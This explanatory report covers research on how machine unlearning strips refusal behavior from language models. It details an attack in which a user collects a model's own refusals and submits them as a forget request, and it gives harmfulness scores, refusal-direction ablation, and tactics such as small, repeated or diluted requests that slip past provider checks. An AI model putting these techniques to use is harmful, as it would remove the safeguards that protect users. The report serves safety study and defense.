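# Unlearning requests that remove refusal and safety behavior from language models

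## What are safety training, unlearning and forget requests?

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen data. Most interest in it comes from privacy and copyright concerns. For example, a person might find that a language model can reproduce their phone number, or a publisher might find pages of a novel in its output, and ask the company that runs the model to make it forget that text. Retraining a large model after every such request would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to adjust the existing model.

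Those unlearning methods can target any text, including the examples a company would least like its model to forget, which show it declining dangerous requests. A model that forgets how to decline may start to comply, and at least two research groups have deliberately caused this.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably. Developers then use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and behave within their policy. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, such as "I can't assist with that".

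*Refusal Is Not an Option*, a paper by Song, Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST, explains that safety training uses two kinds of data. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a suitable refusal, and the developer trains the model to give that refusal a high probability, word by word (supervised fine-tuning). Preference pairs contain a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, with the safe one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the chat model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

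Whichever route the developer takes, the resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, so further training can change it. In harmful fine-tuning, someone deliberately trains the safety-trained model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it complies too. This requires a source of compliant answers. For a fine-tuning baseline on cybersecurity prompts in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) had to generate them with an older Mistral model that had never had safety training. For their unlearning runs, they needed only the refusals that the target model already produced.

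### What unlearning promises

The strict definition of unlearning comes from ordinary data deletion. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the part of D to be forgotten) and R the retain set (the rest of D). Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call an unlearning procedure exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on R. Matching those models' answers on a list of test questions would not be enough. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give slightly different weights.

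Exact unlearning is expensive because it involves retraining the model. Song and colleagues cite an estimate of about $78 million for training GPT-4 once. A scheme called SISA reduces the retraining by splitting the training data into parts and saving checkpoints, so that a deletion requires redoing only the affected part. Even so, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

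Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, aiming to produce a model within some tolerance of the retrained one. A common form of this tolerance, taken from differential privacy, requires that for any set of possible outcomes, the unlearned model's probability of falling in that set is at most e^ε times the retrained model's probability plus a small constant δ, and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Hardly anyone proves such a bound for a language model. Researchers instead check how the model behaves on the forget set and on a sample from the retain set (the term "retain set" often refers to just that sample).

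Yoon and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the field now uses "unlearning" for almost any intervention that stops a model from saying something, including training it to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten subject. That training adds refusals, so readers may see the word used elsewhere for the opposite of the problem in this report, which is the removal of refusals.

A forget request is a request to a provider to make its model forget specified data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as a public service in which users who suspect that a model was trained on their data submit a request, and the developer updates the model and releases the new version to everyone, including people who made no request. Privacy law, such as the right to erasure in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, is part of the motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large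 Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes between a requester, a party that authorizes the change and an operator that carries it out. It also notes that a request need not name any training data, since someone can ask for a fact or an ability to be removed without knowing which documents it came from.

### How the approximate methods work

Most unlearning methods minimize a sum of two terms. The forget term pushes the model away from the forget set, and the retain term penalizes damage on retained examples. Some methods also penalize large changes from the original weights. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

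Let p(y|x) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, p₀(y|x) the same probability for the original model, and r the ratio p/p₀. The ratio starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the model forgets y.

Gradient ascent is the oldest idea and the bluntest. Normal training raises the log-probability of the training text; gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimizing

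L_GA = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set.

The loss has no lower bound because log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero. The optimizer can therefore keep lowering the loss on text that the model has effectively forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. An operator can stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

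DPO serves for unlearning too, if the operator puts the forget set in the place of the rejected answer. With r₊ as the ratio for the preferred answer, r₋ as the ratio for the rejected one, and σ as the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

L_DPO = −(1/b) × average of log σ(b log r₊ − b log r₋).

Here b is the "inverse temperature", a positive number that the operator chooses. Developers use the same formula in safety training, with the refusal as the preferred answer. If the refusal is the rejected answer instead, the same procedure trains the model against it. The operator must still supply a preferred answer. Song and colleagues used Wikipedia text. Another option is "I don't know", though Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way also give that reply to common-knowledge questions.

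Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer altogether. What remains, after a little rearranging, is

L_NPO = (2/b) × average of log(1 + r^b).

This loss cannot fall below zero, which already removes the worst feature of gradient ascent. The gradient shows the rest. Differentiate the NPO loss and the result is the gradient-ascent gradient for each example, multiplied by a weight:

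w = 2r^b / (1 + r^b).

Under gradient ascent that weight is always 1. Under NPO with b = 1 it also starts at 1, but it falls to about 0.67 when the probability of the forgotten text has halved, about 0.18 when it has fallen to a tenth, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. The weight can fall quickly because p is the probability of the whole answer. For a refusal of ten words, reducing each word's probability by a fifth brings r down to about 0.11. A smaller b slows the fall. With b = 0.1 the weight is still 0.89 when the probability has fallen to a tenth, and as b goes to zero NPO approaches gradient ascent.

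Zhang and colleagues also proved a version of this for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. In that setting, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their language-model evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Because no other training data covers these authors, a researcher can fine-tune a model on all of them, make it unlearn some, and compare it with a model fine-tuned without those. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, only NPO with a retain term stayed statistically close to the retrained model while keeping most of its general ability.

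NPO does less damage to the rest of the model, but it still removes the text it is used to forget. If that text is a refusal, the model loses the refusal while staying fluent and capable, which is worse for safety than a model too damaged to give useful answers.

Task-vector subtraction works on the weights directly. The operator trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, takes the difference between the copy's weights θ_F and the original weights θ₀, and subtracts it:

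θ_new = θ₀ − a(θ_F − θ₀).

The number a sets how far the weights move, and plain subtraction means a = 1. The reasoning is that if moving the weights in one direction makes the model more likely to produce the text, moving them in the opposite direction should make it less likely. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists simplicity as the method's advantage and sensitivity to its settings as its weakness.

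Representation misdirection leaves output probabilities alone and goes for the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. Let h(x) be the current activations at a chosen layer and h₀(x) the original ones. The method picks a random direction u once, fixes a length c, and minimizes

L_RM = average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² on the forget set + a × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set,

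where a now weighs the retain term. Text on the forgotten subject thus turns into something close to noise halfway through the network, while retained text passes as before. Xu and colleagues stress that this protection reaches only as far as the sampled retain data. The same caution applies to every retain term, whatever the method.

Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods removes information or only suppresses it. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as attempts at removal and representation misdirection as suppression, but they also review evidence that many of the attempted removals act like suppression. The difference may matter a great deal to a provider handling a privacy complaint. It matters less for refusals, because the refusal is missing from the reply in either case.

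### What a request could target

"Make the model forget its safety training" could mean at least three things, and they call for different forget sets.

The most direct target is the model's own refusals. Song and colleagues sent 520 harmful instructions from a public benchmark to each of two small open models, from Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi families, and kept the replies that a safety classifier marked as safe. The forget set was the resulting 509 refusals from one model and 515 from the other. Those exact sentences may never have appeared in any training data. If they didn't, there is no subset of D to delete, and so no retrained model to compare with, as the strict definition requires. Yoon and colleagues would call the operation behavior control. Gradient ascent and NPO can still be run, because their formulas don't depend on where the text came from.

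A request could instead name the safety-training data, meaning the demonstrations and preference pairs. The strict definition of unlearning fits this case. Yoon and colleagues argue that if training on F gave a model some general ability, correctly unlearning F must remove that ability to the extent that a model retrained without F would lack it. Their main example is mathematical reasoning learned from unauthorized data. The same argument applies to refusals, so the more faithfully a provider unlearns its safety data, the more of the model's refusals should disappear. Outsiders seldom know what those data were, so Song and colleagues used the safe answers in HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference pairs, as a stand-in.

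The vaguest target is a concept such as harmfulness. No set list of documents defines it, so someone has to choose examples, and that choice determines what the model loses. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting "harmful behavior" should cover only step-by-step weapon instructions or much of chemistry as well. There is also evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of a user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the formatting markers just after it cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. These groupings do not always match. In one test, steering the model along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects on its replies. A model could in principle stop refusing and still represent a request as harmful.

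Published experiments mix these categories. Mushtaq and colleagues describe unlearning on the concepts "Cybersecurity" and "Safety", but they built each forget set from the model's own refusals to prompts on that subject (620 refusals from a Mistral model and 700 from a Qwen model in the cybersecurity case). In effect, they targeted refusals on a particular topic. Work that has a model forget *hazardous knowledge*, such as facts useful for making weapons, is different because it aims to make the model safer and keep its refusals.

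### How researchers measure the loss

The experiments repeatedly use a harmfulness score, which is the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. Song and colleagues computed it with LLaMA-Guard, a model built to judge the safety of text, on one set of 300 harmful instructions and another of 4,948. Before unlearning, the Llama model scored 7.3% on the smaller set and 2.8% on the larger, and Phi scored 5.0% and 0.4%.

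The refusal rate is the percentage of test prompts that a model declines to answer. A high rate is a fault when the questions are harmless. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters refused 96 to 100 percent of plainly harmful instructions. The unmodified Mistral model that Mushtaq and colleagues used refused 94 percent of their safety prompts, 67 percent of their cybersecurity prompts and 28 percent of their privacy prompts. A refusal rate after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without the rate on the same prompts before unlearning.

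The two measures are not simple opposites, because a reply can fail to refuse a harmful request and still give no useful help with it. After gradient ascent, some models in Song and colleagues' experiments answered harmful prompts by repeating a single word, and LLaMA-Guard flagged such a reply as unsafe. Song and colleagues marked the runs where most replies had broken down in this way and excluded them from their comparison of harmfulness scores.

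## Why does a model that forgets how to refuse start to comply?

A model that has lost its refusals often answers the question rather than producing nonsense, because safety training mostly changes which reply is likely and leaves in place the knowledge needed for other replies.

### What takes the refusal's place

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token i it computes a score z_i, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

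p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j).

Suppose a user asks a harmful question, and the model gives the opening of its usual refusal a probability of 95%, leaving 5% for all other openings. (For simplicity, this example treats each opening as a single token.) If the refusal's logit drops by 6 and nothing else changes, the odds of a refusal fall by a factor of e^6, or about 403, from 19:1 to about 0.047:1. The probability of a refusal is then about 4.5%.

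The other 95.5% of the probability goes to the openings that used to share 5%, in the same proportions as before. Suppose "Sure" had 3%, a different refusal beginning "I apologize" had 1%, and irrelevant text had 1%. Each grows by a factor of about 19, so "Sure" now has 57% and the other two have 19% each. The model starts to comply more often without being taught to, because it always had a small probability of complying and the original refusal's high probability no longer keeps it small.

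A model can forget one refusal and fall back on another, as with "I apologize" at 19%. But a forget set with several hundred refusals will probably include most of the model's usual refusal phrases, and training then makes them all less likely. If the logit of "I apologize" also drops by 6, the probability of "Sure" rises to about 71%.

Real unlearning changes weights, which moves many logits at once, but a small gradient ascent step of size s applied directly to the logits shows the direction of the change. If the refusal has probability p, its logit falls by s(1 − p), and the logit of every other token k rises by s × p_k. The logit of the most likely alternative, "Sure" in this example, therefore rises the most. The refusal's logit falls only slightly per step at the start, when 1 − p is 0.05, and about nineteen times as much per step once the refusal's probability is down to 4.5%.

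This arithmetic does not guarantee that an answer beginning with "Sure" will be competent. That depends on how extensively safety training had altered the model.

### Refusal in the first few words

In at least some chat models, safety training seems to change little beyond the opening words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to two such models. The Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model from Google began 96.7% with "I am unable".

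Qi and colleagues then compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, which had received no safety training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the pretrained Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the pretrained Gemma to 85.4%, against 0% and 2.1% for the chat versions. But when the pretrained models had to continue replies that began with "I apologize, but I cannot", their rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as those of the chat models.

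A second measurement supports this. Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the pretrained and chat versions and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They attribute this to the training data. Human-written demonstrations rarely start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

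Once a model stops opening its reply with a refusal, little later in the reply prevents it from complying. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models' replies with more and more of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the Llama model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

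These results are about fine-tuning and supplied openings, so applying them to unlearning is an inference. It seems fair to me only for models whose safety training is this shallow, and the depth of safety training varies between models.

 

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a deeper form of training called Staged-Competence. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also held up better when an attacker supplied the opening words. They should lose less of their safety behavior when unlearning removes the opening, but this is a prediction.

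There is also some evidence that information about harm persists deep into a reply even when it doesn't affect the output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if a researcher takes the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and inserts them partway through a harmful reply, the activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text, more clearly the further the reply has gone. The reply's ordinary tokens carry a much weaker signal.

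### A direction inside the model

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a vector, and its direction is the "refusal direction". If v is that vector scaled to length 1, the operation

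x_new = x − (x·v)v

removes from an activation x whatever part of it lies along v.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal vector from the models' activations at every layer and token, the models refused fewer of 100 harmful instructions and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

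The procedure needs no examples of harmful answers, so the models must have drawn the content of their unsafe answers from what they had already learned. It also did little damage to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores of the largest model in each of the five families changed by between +0.1 and −1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that chat models decline to discuss.

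The effect varied, however. On another set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen model with 7 billion parameters complied 79.2% of the time. The edited Llama-2 model of the same size complied 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but only 22.6% with it. For some models, then, a system prompt can restore much of the refusal that the edit removed.

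Arditi and colleagues also caution that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that the two can also diverge under jailbreaks.

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds, for lack of information, or because the model can't do the task. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means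 the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The models refused more often, whether the prompt was harmful or harmless. Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that called for other kinds of refusal. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly. The practical lesson of Arditi's work thus mostly holds in Joad and colleagues' results, since a simple change to the activations still removes safety refusals.

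### Would exact unlearning have the same result?

If a provider grants a request and its model becomes unsafe, the cause could be the request or the unlearning method. Comparing the result with exact unlearning helps to identify which, and the outcome of that comparison depends on whether the request covers real safety-training data or replies that the model generated.

The argument of Yoon and colleagues implies that if the forget set is the provider's entire body of safety-training data, exact unlearning would produce a model that refuses much less. The harm would then follow from granting the request. The pretrained Llama model that Qi and colleagues tested, which gave harmful replies to 68.6% of instructions, is a rough stand-in for such a model. It also lacks the training that teaches chat models to follow instructions, and a model with that training but no safety data might give more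 useful answers to harmful requests.

Suppose the forget set consists of refusals the model generated after training. None of them is in the training data D, so removing the forget set leaves D unchanged. Retraining would give a model from the same distribution as the original, so the original already satisfies the strict definition with ε and δ both zero, and exact unlearning would change nothing. Approximate methods such as gradient ascent and NPO would still make the refusals less likely, and this suppression causes the harm. Song and colleagues measured the damage for both generated refusals and a stand-in for real safety data.

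However, a model may learn some of its refusal behavior in pretraining, and deleting the safety data wouldn't remove that part. Qi and colleagues point out that continuing a refusal once it has begun is a natural pattern in language, so a model should already learn it in pretraining. Safety training mainly adds the tendency to begin one. That tendency was weak in the pretrained models they tested, but a model pretrained on more recent web text, which includes many chatbot conversations, might refuse more often without safety training. Exact unlearning would then do less harm, but it would still do some.

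The effect on safety also depends on the size of the request. Suppose an annotator asks a provider to delete her 500 demonstrations from a collection of 50,000. A model retrained on the other 49,500 would still learn to refuse, so exact unlearning would reduce safety very little. Gradient ascent on those 500 could reduce it much more, because refusals are so similar that making 500 of them unlikely tends to make the rest unlikely too. So even when the data to be deleted is real safety data, an approximate method can cause harm that exact unlearning would have avoided.

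Some of the model's own refusals in the forget set may have been training data. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on replies it generates, and some of those may match the refusals word for word. I don't think this changes the conclusion much.

 A training run that skipped those particular replies would generate similar ones and reward them instead.

The most damaging objection is that a generated reply is evidence of the training data that caused it. When someone finds their phone number in a model's output, that output may be all they can show the provider, since the source document could be anywhere in the training data. It would be absurd for the provider to answer that there is nothing to forget because the output itself was never training data. By the same reasoning, a model's refusals are evidence of its safety data, so the right comparison for the unlearned model is one retrained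 without that data.

This objection holds for any service that accepts requests to remove a fact or an ability without a list of documents. It also fits how Barez and colleagues define unlearning for AI safety: the updated system should no longer show the knowledge or behaviors in the forget set, and should perform as well as before on unrelated tasks. By that definition, a model that stops refusing has unlearned successfully if refusal was in the forget set. A more faithful algorithm could protect refusals when a provider deletes specified training data and most of the safety data remain, but not when the provider has agreed to make the model forget how to refuse.

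### Losing refusals while unlearning something else

A model can also lose its refusals when the forget set contains no refusals. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied representation misdirection, which pushes a model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction. They replaced the random direction with one that corresponds to a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

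Their forget set was text about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and their retain set came from Wikipedia. To find the refusal direction, they trained a simple classifier to tell activations on harmful instructions from activations on harmless ones. Let h₀ be the original model's activation on a piece of forget text, v the concept direction with length 1, and c a positive number. One version of the method trains the model to move that activation to

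h₀ + cv,

which adds the concept. The other version trains it towards

h₀ − c(h₀·v)v,

which takes the concept away.

The table below shows the results of removing a direction. The last column gives accuracy on questions about the hazardous subjects, and unlearning should lower this accuracy.

| Model | Direction taken away | Harmful prompts refused | MMLU | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
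| Llama-3-8B | None (original model) | 98.1% | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 98.1% | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 1.9% | 55.1% | 38.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | None (original model) | 90.3% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 82.7% | 57.6% | 52.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal | 49.0% | 54.2% | 36.8% |

Llama-3-8B went from refusing nearly every harmful prompt to refusing almost none, even though its system prompt included safety instructions. Zephyr-7B still refused about half. Adding the refusal direction raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 3.8% to 100%.

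This unlearning method lowered general ability, as measured by MMLU, by 8.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 4.2 points for Zephyr-7B. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals with a much smaller drop, so the larger drop here probably comes from the method and not from removing refusals.

The random direction is a weaker control than it looks because removing it barely moves the activation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector, so h₀·v is close to zero. The hazardous-knowledge scores hardly changed in the random runs, which supports this. Setting c to 1 would only remove the component, but for the refusal direction Dang and colleagues set c far higher, so the target lay well past zero on the opposite side. The comparison shows that a small push leaves refusals intact, but not that a push in another direction would if it were as large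 as the one along the refusal direction.

Their refusal counts may also be inaccurate, because they counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". Gibberish would therefore count as a lost refusal, as would a refusal worded differently. The published list doesn't include the very common opening "I cannot". It did catch the original Llama-3-8B's refusals 98.1% of the time, but unlearning might have changed the wording of some refusals instead of removing them. Arditi and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by also running a safety classifier on the replies. The 1.9% is best read as the rate of recognizable refusals, and how often the model gave harmful help is unknown.

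The operator chooses the direction in this experiment, so an attacker who can only submit a forget request can't control it. The greater danger is an operator who picks a direction for another purpose and doesn't check its other effects. Dang and colleagues recommend that operators document and review the target concept along with the forget and retain sets before deployment. They leave open whether gradient ascent, NPO and DPO have similar side effects.

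## What happened when researchers had models forget their own refusals?

Song and colleagues tested whether an outsider who can only submit a forget request could stop a model from refusing by collecting its refusals and asking the provider to make the model forget them.

### The scenario

In their simplest scenario, a company offers a language model as a service and carries out every forget request without inspecting it. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send prompts and read replies, but can't see the model's weights or token probabilities and doesn't know which unlearning method the company uses. The attacker sends harmful instructions from a public list, collects the refusals, and submits them as a forget request. The company then releases the updated model to all its users, so anyone can get the harmful answers.

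Song and colleagues call this a worst case. They think it is plausible inside an organization that runs a private model for employees it trusts, and they point out that many earlier studies of unlearning also assume a provider that accepts everything. (They ran separate tests of filters that inspect requests.)

The researchers acted as both attacker and provider, using two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-Instruct (3.8 billion). They had each model forget roughly 500 of its own refusals, using four methods (DPO, NPO, task-vector subtraction and gradient ascent).

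Song and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each method and model, looking for settings that made the model forget the text without much damage to its general ability. A real attacker could not choose these settings. A provider would probably aim for the same balance, so the choice is reasonable, but milder training might cause less harm than they found.

The researchers tested the models on two sets of prompts, HEx-PHI and the larger LLM-LAT, but collected the refusals using instructions from a third benchmark. A high score therefore means that the model stopped refusing well beyond the requests in the forget set.

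### The scores

The table gives the harmfulness scores, along with a "utility" score that averages five tests of general ability.

| Model and method | HEx-PHI | LLM-LAT | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 7.3% | 2.8% | 55.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 61.3% | 56.8% | 54.6 |
| Llama, NPO | 67.0% | 52.6% | 53.9 |
| Llama, task vector | 32.0% | 14.5% | 55.3 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 42.7% | 45.1% | 54.8 |
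| Phi, original | 5.0% | 0.4% | 59.4 |
| Phi, DPO | 77.3% | 77.4% | 57.6 |
| Phi, NPO | 75.7% | 72.7% | 58.5 |
| Phi, task vector | 25.0% | 5.7% | 57.0 |
| Phi, gradient ascent (many garbled replies) | 35.0% | 25.0% | 59.1 |

LLaMA-Guard flagged about 22 of Llama's 300 replies on HEx-PHI before unlearning and 201 after NPO. DPO and NPO did by far the most damage to both models, but it is unclear from the scores which is worse. For Llama, NPO scored higher on HEx-PHI and DPO on LLM-LAT, and with only 300 prompts a gap of less than six points could easily be chance.

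The models remained about as capable as before. Llama's utility fell by at most 1.4 points and Phi's by at most 2.4. The five utility tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. The fluency test is crude because it measures how varied the model's word sequences are, not how good the text is, but the other four tests would still have shown serious damage.

Song and colleagues also checked how thoroughly each model had forgotten the refusals. If P is the probability that a model assigns to the forget set, calculated as e^(−NLL) where NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text, their "retention degree" is

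RD = 100 × P after unlearning / P before unlearning.

For Llama, this was 9.3 after DPO, 8.0 after NPO, 17.0 after task-vector subtraction and 2.8 after gradient ascent. For Phi, it was 9.6 after task-vector subtraction and below 1 after the other three methods.

These results would worry me if I ran such a service. After processing a forget request, a provider will naturally check whether the model has forgotten the text and whether it still works. After NPO, Llama retained 8% of the forget set by this measure and had lost 1.4 points of utility, so the provider would conclude that the update had gone well. Neither check includes harmful requests, so the provider wouldn't notice that the model now gives unsafe replies to two thirds of them.

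The retention degree is also a poor predictor of how harmful a model becomes. Of the four methods, gradient ascent left Llama with the lowest retention, but the resulting harmfulness scores were well below those for DPO and NPO.

### Why the multipliers are so large

The paper's most striking figure is that unlearning made a model up to 193.5 times as harmful. This figure comes from the Phi model, whose LLM-LAT score rose from 0.4 to 77.4 after DPO. The ratio is so large mostly because the original score was so low.

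A score of 0.4% means LLaMA-Guard flagged about 20 of the original model's 4,948 replies. After DPO unlearning, it flagged 3,831. If it had flagged 30 of the original replies, the multiplier would have been about 128, even though the unlearned model would be just as dangerous. On HEx-PHI, where the original Phi scored 5.0%, the same unlearned model has a multiplier of only 15.5. The scores rose by much closer amounts, 77.0 percentage points on LLM-LAT and 72.3 on HEx-PHI.

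The averages in Song and colleagues' abstract, an 11-fold rise in harmfulness for Llama and a 61.8-fold rise for Phi, have the same weakness. The Phi figure matches the average of eight ratios, one for each combination of method and test set, and two of those ratios (193.5 and about 182) make up three quarters of the total. The Phi average also includes the gradient-ascent runs, even though many of their replies were garbled.

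So a multiplier depends mostly on how well the model refused before the attack. To judge the danger to its users, a provider needs the percentage of harmful requests that get unsafe replies after the attack, which was 53% to 77% for DPO and NPO.

### Forgetting public safety data instead

Song and colleagues compared the models' own refusals with three other forget sets. The first contained harmful instructions paired with safe answers from HH-RLHF, which they used as a substitute for real safety data. The second contained only the safe answers. For the third, they had Llama and Phi forget each other's refusals.

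All three made the models more harmful, but less so than forgetting their own refusals did. After DPO on the HH-RLHF pairs, Llama scored 28.0% on HEx-PHI, compared with 61.3% after forgetting its own refusals. Phi scored 7.0%, compared with 77.3%. Phi's original score was 5.0%, so the HH-RLHF pairs added about six flagged replies out of 300, which could be chance.

The way unlearning shifts token probabilities may explain this. Forgetting the model's usual refusal makes compliance more likely, as in the earlier example with "Sure". But if the forget set contains a sentence that the model would almost never write, the most likely alternative is still its usual refusal, which may lose little probability or even gain some. HH-RLHF contains answers from other assistants, and Phi's own answers presumably don't sound much like them. This explanation is an inference from a simplified case, and Song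 and colleagues didn't test it.

If this is right, the weak result for HH-RLHF shouldn't reassure a provider that is asked to delete part of its actual safety data. A model that learned to refuse from a particular set of demonstrations may write refusals that closely resemble them, so unlearning those demonstrations could do nearly as much damage as unlearning the model's own replies. Nobody outside the provider could easily check this, because the data are usually private.

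### Smaller, repeated and mixed requests

Five hundred near-identical refusals in one request might look suspicious, so Song and colleagues tried three less conspicuous versions. They left out gradient ascent because it produced garbled replies.

They first reduced the size of the forget set. The damage generally shrank with it, but 50 examples still raised the HEx-PHI score about fivefold on average. If each model had risen by exactly that factor, Llama would have reached about 36% and Phi 25%. (The average also covers forget sets in which they had mixed the refusals with other text, so these are only rough guides.)

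Capping the size of requests therefore won't help a provider much unless the cap is very low, since a person with a genuine privacy complaint could easily submit 50 short passages. The fivefold figure may also understate the risk. A smaller forget set usually means fewer updates to the weights, so some of the reduction in damage could come from shorter training. A provider that kept training until the model had thoroughly forgotten all 50 examples might do more harm.

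Song and colleagues then sent Llama a series of requests with 30 examples each, unlearning each one before sending the next. The harmfulness scores tended to rise with every request. With task-vector subtraction, the scores eventually jumped because the model had collapsed. After seven rounds of unlearning its own refusals, its utility had fallen from 55.3 to 18.5, a drop that a provider would notice.

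The gradual rise under DPO and NPO is more troublesome for a provider that compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose the provider tolerates an increase of up to 5 points in the harmfulness score, and each of ten small requests adds 3. It would approve all ten and end up with a model that is 30 points worse. To catch this, it would have to keep comparing new versions with the original model and count requests across time and accounts.

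In the third test, Song and colleagues mixed the attacker's refusals with passages from the Harry Potter books, as if a publisher had asked to have those passages removed. A provider might create a similar mix by unlearning many people's forget requests together to save money. With ten passages for every refusal, the models' harmfulness scores were still an average of 6.2 times the original.

Without dilution, the three remaining methods had raised the two models' HEx-PHI scores by an average factor of 9.6. Adding more than 5,000 benign passages therefore reduced that factor by only about a third. This makes sense, because unlearning a passage about wizards doesn't make refusals likely again. A retain set containing refusals might restore them, but other people's forget requests don't provide one.

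Dilution even made the attack stronger in one case. Llama's score after task-vector subtraction rose when Song and colleagues added benign text. They suggest that this method works better on varied text. They measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of the examples' meaning, and adding one benign passage per refusal raised it from 0.620 to 0.809 for Llama's forget set. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of forget sets, so the explanation could be wrong, but a provider that uses task vectors shouldn't count on large batches for protection.

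The experiment increased the size of the batch but kept the number of refusals at about 500. It shows that a large batch doesn't protect a model from the harm of forgetting that many refusals. It doesn't show whether forgetting 20 refusals in a batch of several thousand would do much harm.

### When the classifier flags nonsense

All these scores depend on LLaMA-Guard, which can mark a garbled reply as unsafe. In Song and colleagues' example, the model answered a request for help breaking into a safe with "I" followed by "as" over and over, which is of no use to someone trying to open one.

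The classifier's purpose helps to explain the mistake. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama Guard 3, the version that Song and colleagues cite, as a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect text that violates safety policies in specific categories of harm. It labels text as safe or unsafe, but a string of repeated words doesn't clearly fit either label and probably looks little like the classifier's training examples.

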